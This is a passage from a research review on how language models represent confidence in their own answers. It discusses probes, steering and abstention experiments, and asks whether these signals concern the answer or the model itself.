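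Probes can also be trained to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. To compute it, the experimenter samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the entropy of the groups. If eight of ten answers to the Zurich question amount to "Switzerland" and two to "Austria", the semantic entropy is about 0.72 bits, regardless of phrasing. According to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), linear probes can estimate this quantity from the hidden states of a single run, even before the model has written any of its answer, and they generalize to new tasks better than probes trained on accuracy. This would make sense if activations indicate the lack of a settled answer more directly than they indicate a wrong one. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, so even a perfect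 semantic entropy probe would miss these errors.

### Recall and truth

Cheang and colleagues tested directly whether probes can detect confident errors. They used their division between unassociated errors, where the model has little stored about the subject, and associated ones, like naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. For each kind of error they trained probes on 1,000 correct completions and 1,000 errors, and tested them on 200 of each:

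| Predictor, Llama 3 8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The results for Mistral were similar, with the last-token probe scoring 0.92 and 0.63. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

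Some of the difference arises because they sorted the errors by blocking attention to the subject's name, and this sorting itself selects associated errors that resemble correct answers. But the probe at the subject's name shows the same drop, even though blocking attention doesn't affect the position it reads.

They also found a likely reason why unassociated errors are easy to detect. In each group, they measured the cosine similarity between the last-token vectors of different prompts, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the early layers it was about 0.9 for every group because the prompts shared a template. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, since each subject had added its own information. It was still about 0.5 for unassociated errors because little information specific to the subject had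 reached the last token.

A probe can detect this bunching even if the model doesn't represent its own ignorance. An experimenter can infer from a vector without subject-specific content that recall has failed, just as a customer can infer from an empty shelf, without a sign, that a shop has run out of bread. To show that the model represents the failure, one would have to find a later component that responds to the missing content.

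Recall and correctness usually go together, but when they differ on the error test, these probes mostly track recall, which is the cue. A follower of Dretske could say that the signal has the function of indicating correctness and misrepresents it in associated errors, but would need evidence that training preserved the signal because it indicated correctness. A probe's success doesn't provide that evidence.

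### Predicting errors without the model's own states

The Wikipedia figures in the last table are already a form of the source test. On unassociated errors, page views alone reach 0.87 and the probes reach 0.91–0.93, so the model's activations predict these errors only slightly better than the subject's fame does.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, ran a stricter comparison on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They asked 500 questions from each of six sets, three of factual recall and three of mathematics, and drew ten answers to each question. Their probes used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They predicted whether the semantic entropy of the ten answers would be above the median, not whether the model would be wrong.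 The probes first became useful, defined as an AUROC of at least 0.65 at two neighbouring depths, after an average of 7% of the layers for recall and 28% for mathematics.

The early signal of whether a model can recall a fact may reflect little more than which words the question contains. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier that saw only the question's words, ignoring their order and giving rare words more weight. The early probe failed to beat this classifier in 9 of the 11 combinations of model and recall set. For the 7B chat model on questions about popular subjects, the probe scored 0.80 at the first layer and the classifier scored 0.84.

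Later layers did better, and the same model's best layer scored 0.88. Ghosh and colleagues included only combinations in which the best layer beat the word counts, so the fact that it did in all 24 can't count as a finding. Each score also rests on about a hundred questions, so differences of a few hundredths are unreliable. The clearest advantage was in grade-school arithmetic, where word counts scored between 0.50 and 0.63 and the probe's best layer between 0.68 and 0.75.

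Comparing answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this for models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer, hidden states added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty. But they could still separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. This is better evidence that hidden states contain information about the particular attempt. It doesn't show that the information is only in the hidden states, because the attempts also differ in their written reasoning, and a careful reader might notice which one had gone wrong.

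### Does a model's own state predict its errors best?

Another language model can serve as this kind of outside reader. If Llama's activations on a question predict Gemma's errors as well as Gemma's own do, the probe on Gemma is probably detecting the question's difficulty. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics questions. All probes used activations from the end of the question.

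On the full test sets, a model's own activations predicted its errors no better than the best other model's activations did, except that Gemma's had a small advantage on factual questions. Gemma's activations were also usually the best at predicting the other models' errors, so they may just be more informative in general. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that predict each other's correctness. Across five families of models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, a model was not consistently better than others at predicting its own correctness, whether or not the predictor had seen the answer.

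Ashuach and colleagues suspected that a model's own activations predict its errors better than another model's do, but that agreement between the models hides this advantage. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe on Llama's activations could predict Gemma's errors by picking up Llama's own chances of success. The researchers therefore trained the probes on all questions but scored them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from recall. There was no advantage in mathematics, and on one set of grade-school problems other models' activations did better at most depths.

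The advantage in factual recall is small. In a version of the experiment with a larger Qwen model as an additional rival, Gemma's own probe scored 0.034 higher than the best rival's on trivia questions, averaged over layers. This gain was 6.8% of the distance between the rival's score and a perfect score, which implies scores of about 0.50 for the rival and 0.53 for Gemma's own probe. The same calculation for Llama gives about 0.49 and 0.50, so its own probe was no better than guessing. In the best layer, Gemma's own probe reached about 0.56 and Llama's about 0.53.

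Scoring only the disagreements also puts the rival at a disadvantage. On these questions, the rival model is wrong whenever the target is right. If the rival's activations indicate its own success, a probe that relies on them will rank the target's wrong answers above its right ones. The target's probe could then score higher even if the target's activations carried no signal about its own success. This can't explain all of Gemma's advantage, since its own probe scored above 0.5, but it may explain much of Llama's.

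In mathematics, word counts are poor predictors of whether a model will be consistent on a grade-school problem, but another model's activations predict its success as well as its own do. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in the structure of the problem, which word counts discard and any competent model picks up. In factual recall, one model may have stored a fact that another lacks, so a model's own states could contain information about its errors that another model's states don't. Passing the source test to this extent still doesn't make a signal a metarepresentation, since the first-order "Switzerland" activity would pass it too.

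### What an experimenter can read and what the model uses

Like any probe's results, these prediction scores don't show that the model itself uses the information, and Ashuach and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. The experiment with 30 answers suggests that models don't use some of the information, because a probe could choose better answers than the model's sampling did.

Interventions can address this, but they may change something other than what the probe was meant to measure. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. Fewer than 0.1% of the neurons were enough to predict hallucinations reliably across varied scenarios, and the same neurons were already predictive in the base models, before chat training. Intervening on these neurons showed a causal link to over-compliance,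 a tendency to go along with requests too readily.

A neuron that makes a model more likely to answer will tend to be active before wrong answers, because the model will then answer questions it should decline. The neuron would predict errors without representing them. The "H-neurons" could therefore be modulating signals with first-order content, or no content, even though the model uses them and they generalise well.

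The best evidence that models use a signal related to errors comes from *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025), which studies when models retract an answer without being asked to check it. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" when asked for a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace for her in a separate conversation. The study included only wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way, so the model had the knowledge it needed to correct itself, but it seldom did. On questions like this one, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers, Olmo 2 7B 13% and Qwen 2.5 7B 11%.

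Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 answers to unrelated factual questions, half correct and half false, with the false ones written by GPT-4 Turbo. When applied at the end of the models' own answers, the probes were poor at telling right from wrong but much better at predicting which answers the models would retract. Yang and Jia describe the probes as reading the model's momentary belief, and interpret most failures to retract as cases where the model treated its answer as true at that moment.

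Next, they changed the signal by steering with a vector equal to the average activation at the last token of the correct answers in the unrelated set minus the average for the incorrect ones. In three models and on two sets of questions, subtracting this vector at the last token of a new answer made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and adding it reduced retractions almost to zero. On the first set, Llama retracted 93% of its incorrect answers after the subtraction and, judging by the published precision, about 87% of its correct ones.

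The important cases in the error test are right answers that the internal state marks as wrong, because later processing follows the state rather than the truth. One would expect this of a representation that can be false. A correlation between a probe's output and mistakes is not evidence of this kind.

Yang and Jia also traced how the signal acts. Without steering, Llama ended its reply right after the answer 74% of the time in the first set of questions. After the subtraction, it almost never stopped there and typically went on to mention something like the person's birthplace, which could expose the error. To test whether steering did more than keep Llama from stopping, they added the word "is" after each answer so that the model had to continue. Llama then retracted 57% of its wrong answers without steering and 97% with it. Patching the steered *value vectors*, the content that attention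 copies from the answer to later positions, brought the retraction rate to 98%, while patching only how strongly later positions attended to the answer brought it to 59%.

Later positions therefore read something different from the answer when the signal is low, and the models respond by continuing instead of stopping, adding information to check, or denying that the answer fits. When Yang and Jia trained the models to end with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", the original direction still controlled the newly worded verdict. This is a good result on the use test. The evidence is weaker in arithmetic. Subtracting the direction around the first mistake led to a correct result in 38% of 188 wrong solutions, but adding it also did so in 18%, so some solutions improve whenever something disturbs the model at that point.

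The evidence is less favourable on the separation test. Because the effect passes through the content that later positions copy from the answer, the "belief" may be part of how the model represents the answer rather than a separate state that assesses it. However, Yang and Jia showed that it differs from ordinary uncertainty, since the entropy of the answer's tokens and the variation among repeated answers predicted retraction barely better than chance (0.51–0.53).

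### A true statement or a reliable model

Calling this signal a belief raises the question of what the belief is about. A state that "Hillary Clinton was born in New York" is false is about Clinton, and it is first-order. A state that the model's answers to such questions are unreliable is about the model. Experiments on a model's own answers can hardly distinguish the two, because the model's answer is wrong exactly when the statement it has made is false. They come apart when someone else makes the statement:

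| Statement in a user's message | A signal for truth | A signal for the model's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| "Zurich is in Switzerland" | High | High |
| "Zurich is in Austria" | Low | High |
| A true claim about a village the model knows nothing about | No clear value | Low |
| A false claim about the same village | No clear value | Low |

The direction in the retraction study looks like a signal for truth. Yang and Jia derived it from answers the model had not written, and it then controlled how the model treated its own answers. A signal that works for anyone's answers is more plausibly about the answer than about the model's performance. Uncertainty measures failed to predict retraction, which also fits this reading, since one can be unsure about a statement without taking it to be false.

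On Sperber's broad notion, even a signal for truth could be a metarepresentation. The sentence a model has written is a public representation, and a state meaning "that sentence is false" would represent one of its properties. But the state could equally mean that Clinton was born somewhere else, which is about Clinton and not the sentence, and the model would retract its answer in either case. Even if the state were about the sentence, it would represent text that any reader can see, not the model's internal states.

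Signals at the end of the question are better candidates for a state about the model. The model has not yet made a statement whose truth they could indicate, and semantic entropy is by definition a measure of how much the model's answers would vary. A state with that content might meet the lighter notion of metarepresentation, if a disposition to give scattered answers counts as a property of the model's representations. But these signals do badly on the source test, because the words of the question predict much of what they predict. They might represent that the question is hard or, like the feature for the ordinary concept of the unknown, that anyone would have difficulty finding an answer.

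The probing experiments also don't show that a model uses these signals. An experimenter could test this by changing the end-of-question signal while keeping the facts the model recalls the same, then checking whether the model hedges, looks for the answer in a supplied document, or reasons for longer. The signal with the best evidence of use is therefore probably about the statement, while the end-of-question signal, which is more plausibly about the model, still lacks such evidence. Confidence that forms at the token after a completed answer could be about both, because by then the model has an answer to assess and its activations may retain information about how it produced that answer.

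## Confidence signals formed after the answer is complete

Once a model has written "Switzerland", its computation at the next position can use both the question and the complete answer. A signal formed there could assess the answer using evidence that played no part in producing it. Research on human decisions explains precisely when this matters.

### Three models of confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe a person who decides whether a stimulus is moving left or right and then states how confident they are. The true direction $d$ is −1 or 1. The person has noisy internal evidence $X_{act}$ and makes the choice $a = 1$ if it is positive and $a = -1$ otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the choice matches the truth, given the evidence $X_{conf}$ that the person has for judging it:

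$$z = P(a = d \mid X_{conf}, a)$$

In a *first-order* model, $X_{conf}$ is the same as $X_{act}$. In a *postdecisional* model, it is $X_{act}$ plus evidence that arrives after the choice. In a *second-order* model, it is a separate sample that may correlate with $X_{act}$, and the person has to infer how good the hidden evidence behind the choice probably was. These names describe how a system computes its confidence, not what the confidence is about, so a second-order computation could still produce a first-order state in the sense used so far.

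Suppose someone has to say whether Zurich is in Switzerland or Austria. Positive evidence favours Switzerland and negative evidence favours Austria. The evidence averages 1 if the truth is Switzerland and −1 if it is Austria, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If both are equally likely beforehand, evidence $x$ gives

$$P(\text{Switzerland} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

By bad luck, the evidence comes out at −0.4 and the person answers "Austria". Their confidence in this answer depends on the model:

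| Model | What the person has to go on afterwards | Confidence in "Austria" |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | The same −0.4 | 0.69 |
| Postdecisional | −0.4 and a new sample of 1.2, which add up to 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Second-order | A separate sample of 1.2, and the fact that the answer was "Austria" | 0.32 |

In the first-order case, the person chose whichever side the evidence favoured, so confidence based on that same evidence never falls below 0.5. In the second-order case, the probability of Austria would be 0.08 based on the separate sample alone. But someone with evidence of this quality answers correctly 84% of the time, so the answer "Austria" is itself a reason to think that Austria is right, and confidence rises to 0.32. If the separate sample were 0, favouring neither side, confidence would be 0.84. Fleming and Daw call this inference "computationally equivalent to inferring the performance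 of another actor".

The postdecisional and second-order models both allow people to notice their errors, so error detection alone can't show which is right. There is some evidence for both in people. The recordings in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* indicate that the brain keeps accumulating evidence after a choice, as the postdecisional model assumes. In the two experiments of *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, people judged their accuracy better when they had information about their own response, which only the second-order model predicts.

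A language model that always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding) is like the first-order person if it can judge its answer only by its output probabilities. If "Switzerland" has a probability of 0.88 and "Austria" 0.12, it answers "Switzerland", and no other answer can look better by those probabilities.

The argument is weaker for open questions, which have many possible answers. If the most likely answer has a probability of only 0.3, it is probably wrong according to the model's probabilities, even though no other answer is more likely. A model could therefore reject some of its answers without a second signal. Rejections that the output probabilities don't predict would be better evidence for a second signal.

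### A rating that forms before the request for it

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They wanted to know whether the model computes the rating when the prompt asks for it, or earlier and automatically. The newline straight after the answer is a good place to look, because the model's activations there can't depend on the request that follows.

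They subtracted the average activity of low-confidence cases from that of high-confidence cases and steered with the difference. Steering at the newline raised or lowered the confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21–25 of 62. At the colon just before the rating, the effect peaked later, in layers 30–35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline or at the colon before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first word. The lack of effect at the colon before the answer counts against a first-order account, on which the activity that produces the answer should also determine the confidence in it.

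The researchers transplanted newline activity between questions to test whether the newline holds an evaluation of the answer or only a copy that the model evaluates later. Activity from a low-confidence case lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and activity from a high-confidence case raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Both effects went beyond the disruption that any transplant causes. The second result is better evidence for an evaluation, because a copied answer to a different question would fit the new question badly and so should have lowered the rating.

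Blocking attention showed part of the route that the confidence information takes. With a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the final colon to the newline changed the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control position. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. But with the longer prompt, blocking attention to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information can travel through the hundred or so tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues regard the stored rating as the main route but not the only one.

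Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the newline explained 38%. Much of what determines stated confidence is therefore present at the newline but not in those probabilities.

### Which of its wrong answers a model rejects

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same state helps a model find its mistakes. The study, which Daw co-authored, directly applies his and Fleming's distinction. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions by greedy decoding and rated its confidence. A new prompt then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, "Y" or "N". A last prompt asked what it believed the correct answer was.

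The model endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Before rounding, this gives a sensitivity of $d' = 1.67$, where

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of right answers endorsed}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of wrong answers endorsed})$$

and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A $d'$ of zero would mean that the verdicts didn't distinguish right from wrong at all. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

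The most important comparison covers only the wrong answers. The table gives AUROC scores for predicting which of them the model would reject and, among those it replaced, which replacements would be right:

| Predictor | Model rejects its wrong answer | Replacement is right |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.481 | 0.518 |
| Stated confidence | 0.737 | 0.524 |
| Probe at the newline | 0.958 | 0.614 |

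An appendix table gives 0.530 and 0.703 for the first two numbers in the middle column, which makes little difference. Token probabilities barely predict which wrong answers the model rejects, so a first-order account based on them doesn't explain the rejections.

Because every answer in that comparison is wrong, the score of 0.958 shows how well the probe predicts the model's own verdict shortly before the model gives it, not how well it separates errors from correct answers. Across all the questions, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Stated confidence was also slightly worse than token probabilities at predicting whether the first answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.76. The information that the newline adds to the token probabilities is mostly about what the model will do next.

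To test whether the newline affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with average vectors, which reduced $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09 on 1,000 questions. Restoring the original activity at the newline in layer 30 raised it to 0.89. Restoring activity at the next token had no effect, even though a probe could predict the verdict there too. Removing the newline's activity from an otherwise normal run had no effect either. The answer's last token carries much of the same information, and removing activity at both tokens did more damage than removing it at the last token alone. The newline's activity can therefore support error detection, but it isn't necessary for it.

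### Does the model know which errors it can fix?

When the model rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always gave a different one next time, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Kumaran and colleagues take the 0.614 in the table as evidence that the newline state contains information about whether the model has the knowledge to correct itself. This is the study's most interesting claim for this report, because a state with that content would be about the model's abilities.

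The evidence for it is thin, since 0.614 is not far above chance. A classifier that saw only the words and lengths of the question and answer scored 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer would be right. If the two scores cover the same answers, the activations add little. The equivalent score in Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.679. It was 0.862 on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. But the researchers analysed only the cases whose correct label was "neutral", so the probe merely had to predict whether the model would switch to that label.

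A simpler state could also explain the result. After the model answers "Austria", its activity at the newline might include "Switzerland", because it has recalled the right country by then. A probe could learn that corrections succeed when there is such a strong alternative. The state it reads would then be about Zurich and not about the model's abilities.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the signal for the verdict is independent of how reliably the model can retrieve an answer. They measured reliability by sampling 20 answers to each question, trained a probe to predict it, and found that this probe's weight vector was almost at right angles to the verdict probe's (cosine similarity 0.007). This doesn't show that the two signals are independent. For weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, the covariance between the probes' scores is

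$$\text{Cov}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h) = w_1^{T}\, \Sigma\, w_2$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose one probe reads only the first number in the activations and the other only the second. Their weight vectors are at right angles, but if the two numbers rise and fall together, so will the scores. Better evidence comes from regressions in which the newline probe improved predictions of the second answer's correctness even after the researchers had included the measure of reliability.

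### Declining to answer

Confidence would be more useful to a model if it affected decisions that weren't framed as questions about confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four answers and then with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, calculated from its output probabilities, predicted whether it would decline in the second far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

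They then steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence. It declined 66.5% of the time under the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% of the time under the strongest high-confidence steering. In a statistical analysis, shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of this effect and changes in the model's rule for when to decline accounted for 26%.

The 67% is less informative than it looks. The researchers measured the shift in confidence as the change in the gap between the probability of the best real answer and that of option 5, "decline". Under greedy decoding, the model declines exactly when option 5 has the highest probability, so the gap nearly determines the outcome by definition. The researchers also applied the steering at the end of the prompt, before the model had chosen anything. Competition among the five options could produce these results without an evaluation of a completed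 answer.

The last part of the study is better evidence that models use confidence as information. The prompt told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100 percent. Both the threshold and the model's earlier confidence strongly predicted whether it declined. The same confidence can therefore lead a model to answer under one threshold and decline under another, which a signal with a fixed effect on the output could not do. However, the prompt's wording mattered a great deal. Gemma hardly responded to the original version, and the researchers chose the most effective of 20 paraphrases.

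### Confidence as commitment

The abstention study also found that, in all four models, stated confidence helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed this up with eight models, including four that write out their reasoning. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or to reply "I don't know".

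Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For confidence based on token probabilities, there was no reliable difference. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activity just after the answer, before the prompt had mentioned the decision, predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with only 0.66. The same kind of probe on activity before the answer reached only 0.68 for the decision, so most of the signal forms during or just after the answer.

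A gap of this kind doesn't by itself show that stated confidence is about something other than correctness. Suppose the model had a rough estimate of whether its answer was right and declined whenever the estimate was low. The estimate would predict the decision better than it predicted correctness, because only the decision depends directly on the estimate.

To rule this out, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that token probabilities could linearly predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). He argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither. He concludes that it is best understood as a readout of the model's readiness to commit.

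This inference works only if the noise enters when the model states its rating. If the model instead makes one flawed estimate after answering and bases both the rating and the later decision on it, they will share its error. For example, if the model wrongly takes its answer "Canberra" to be doubtful, it will give a low rating and then decline. The remainder will include this shared error, so it will predict the decision but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

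The state may therefore represent correctness and often be mistaken, or it may be a disposition to stand by the answer, with no content about correctness. If it is such a disposition, it's doubtful that it represents the commitment either. A person's decision to leave a party at ten predicts when they will leave because it causes them to leave then, but it isn't a belief about when they will leave. The experiments support a causal role of this kind. Steering Gemma 4 with the part of the stated-confidence direction that was at right angles to the token-probability direction changed how often the model declined.

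### What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

Training could in principle give a model a better signal than its default one. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten models, each with a probe on its activations, to predict how likely they were to get multiple-choice questions right. Unlike the ratings in the previous experiments, the models made these predictions before answering. On the test questions, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

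The trained models relied on two signals. On questions close to the training data, their predictions followed their true accuracy. On more distant questions, the predictions followed output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the three others 0.01, its accuracy on the question, meaning the probability it gives the right option, is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88. A prediction that follows consistency will be badly wrong here, and the trained models made many mistakes of this kind on medical questions.

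The researchers describe a model's reading of its own consistency as first-person metacognition. They contrast it with third-person metacognition, in which a model learns how well it does on a topic from its results, as an outside observer could. The first-person signal appeared early in training and transferred to new subjects, while the third-person signal appeared later and didn't transfer. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy.

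The third-person signal may be more about the model than the first-person signal is. The first-person signal tracks consistency, which is a property of the state that produces the answer, so a network can obtain it by starting to work out the answer and measuring how strongly one option leads. This is a first-order estimate in Fleming and Daw's sense. The third-person signal, such as the knowledge that the model does badly on ophthalmology, doesn't depend on any activity in the current run. It is still clearly about the model if the network represents it that way and not just as "ophthalmology questions are hard". Training on a single model's results doesn't distinguish these two representations, because the training data mark only the topics that are hard for that model as hard.

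Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its consistent errors from its internal signals, since a firmly held false belief can produce the same signal as a true one. But in the error-detection study, Gemma rejected some of its greedy answers, and token probabilities didn't predict which. Both can be true if the model, when reading a finished answer, draws on knowledge it didn't use to produce it. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to a person who can't recall a name but may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

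### Judging someone else's answer

The comparison with recognition makes it less likely that the signal is about the model, because recognising that "Austria" is wrong doesn't require knowing who suggested it. To test whether Gemma's verdicts depend on having written the answer itself, Kumaran and colleagues had it check wrong answers that GPT-4o wrote to 1,929 of the questions, and labelled each one as "the candidate's". Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible wrong answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones on the right topic and 2% of the unrelated ones. It endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions.

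This need not mean that the model favours its own work, because its own wrong answer is by definition the one it found most convincing, and so the hardest to reject. Probes trained on Gemma's own answers also predicted its verdicts on the clearly wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.84, which makes it even less likely that the signal is specific to the model's own answers.

These cases also separate the quality of an answer from the quality of the model's knowledge. After seeing the wrong answer, the model answered between 75% and 83% of the questions correctly, so it knew the right answer in most cases. A state that represented the model's knowledge of the subject should therefore have been high, but the verdicts and the probe that predicts them tracked how well the written answer fit the question.

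The model could even reject these answers by a first-order route. As it reads "The candidate's answer:", it presumably predicts "Switzerland", and the text then continues with "Austria". That mismatch would be enough to raise doubts. This route isn't available for the model's own greedy answers, since they are what it predicts. The two kinds of rejection may therefore work differently. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the candidate's answers still affect the newline state after removing the effect of their token probabilities.

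### The five tests

The post-answer state does well on the *separation test*. Researchers can raise or lower the rating while the answer stays the same, and among wrong answers the probe's score has almost no correlation with the token probabilities (0.02). These results show that the state is separate from the strength of the answer, but not that it is separate from another first-order state, such as one that represents whether Zurich is in Austria.

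The results of the *source test* are less conclusive. A classifier given only which words occurred in the question and answer scored just 0.564 at predicting the verdict, so simple cues in the text can't explain it. However, the model reaches its verdict in a fresh run, from a prompt containing the whole question and answer, without the activity that produced the answer. The relevant comparison is therefore with another language model that reads the same text. Ashuach and colleagues made this comparison for states at the end of the question, but not for states that form after the answer.

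The result of the *generality test* depends on what the signal is proposed to represent. A signal for whether an answer fits its question should respond to trivia, mathematics and other people's answers, and the post-answer signal does seem to have this range. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe for the verdict on the sentence-comparison task, and it scored 0.934 on trivia, although a probe trained on trivia scored only 0.587 on sentence comparison. As in the retraction study, this breadth suggests that the signal is about the answer and not about the model's own processing.

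The state passes the *use test* more clearly than any signal discussed so far. The rating draws on it, restoring it brings back the verdict, and activity at the same position predicts whether the model will change its answer or withhold it. These different responses all make sense if the state's content is that the answer is wrong, which on Millikan's account makes a good case that the state is a representation. But they also make sense if the content is about Zurich, and none of them requires the content to refer to the model.

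In the *error test*, later processing follows the state when the state differs from the truth. Gemma rejected about 2% of its right answers, and the models in the commitment study also withheld some correct answers. The state can therefore be mistaken, like the signal in the retraction study, but the mistake is about whether the answer is right. No one has yet constructed cases in which an unreliable process produces a right answer, such as a lucky guess on a subject the model knows nothing about. Such cases would distinguish a state about the answer from a state about the model's processing.

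### Second-order computation without second-order content

One could reply that second-order computation is by definition about the language model itself, because in Fleming and Daw's account the person infers the hidden evidence, $X_{act}$, behind their own choice. A state that represented $X_{act}$ would be a metarepresentation on the lighter notion, and perhaps more than that if it also represented $X_{act}$ as possibly misleading.

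But a system can get the right result without such a state. In the Zurich example, where the two samples are independent, the whole second-order inference after the answer "Austria" comes down to

$$\log \frac{P(\text{Switzerland})}{P(\text{Austria})} = 2X_{conf} - 1.67$$

The 1.67 comes from such a person being right 84% of the time. A network could learn to subtract 1.67 whenever the answer is "Austria" and add it whenever the answer is "Switzerland". It would then give the same confidence as someone who reasons about their own evidence, but nothing in it would represent that evidence. Fleming and Daw present their model as a description of the problem a system solves and leave open how the system does so.

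The language-model experiments also haven't shown that models perform this inference. They rule out confidence that depends only on token probabilities, but a postdecisional model could explain the same results. In such a model, the network draws again on its stored information about Zurich at the newline, and this extra evidence sometimes outweighs the evidence behind the answer. The computation would then be second-order only in the loose sense that it happens later and uses partly different information.

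To test whether a model infers the quality of the evidence behind an answer, an experimenter could keep the question and answer the same and vary what the prompt says about the answerer, for example that it gets 90% or 50% of such questions right. A model that makes this inference should assign higher confidence to the answer when the stated accuracy is 90%, especially if it knows little about the subject itself. If it does, the experimenter could then remove the statement about reliability and present the same answers as the model's own, in subjects where the model is usually right and subjects where it is usually wrong. If confidence depended on the model's record in a subject, beyond how well the answer fits the question, that would be better evidence than any of the results so far that the confidence signal represents something about the model. The experimenter would still need to show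 that the network represents this record as its own, and not just as a fact about which subjects are difficult.

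## Experiments in which a model reports on its own activations

A model's confidence rating may reflect only an assessment of its answer, which any reader could make. Researchers have therefore devised questions whose correct answers depend on the model's own activations. In one design, the model learns to predict labels that the experimenter computed from its activations. In the other, the experimenter adds a vector to the activations and asks the model whether it notices anything.

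### Labels computed from activations

In neurofeedback, a person watches a number that a computer derives from their brain activity, such as a fear score while they look at pictures of spiders, and tries to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They used short first-person sentences about moral and immoral acts, such as telling a baby that one loves her or hates her. For each sentence, they averaged the residual stream at one layer over the sentence's $T$ tokens and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction $u$:

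$$s = u \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Sentences with high scores got one label and sentences with low scores got another. A prompt then listed up to several hundred labelled sentences, and the model had to predict the label of a new one.

One of the directions came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are ordered from the direction along which the activations vary most to the one along which they vary least. Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels better with more examples. It did best on the morality direction, and better on early principal components than on late ones, but always worse than an ideal observer with direct access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and report a small part of their own activity.

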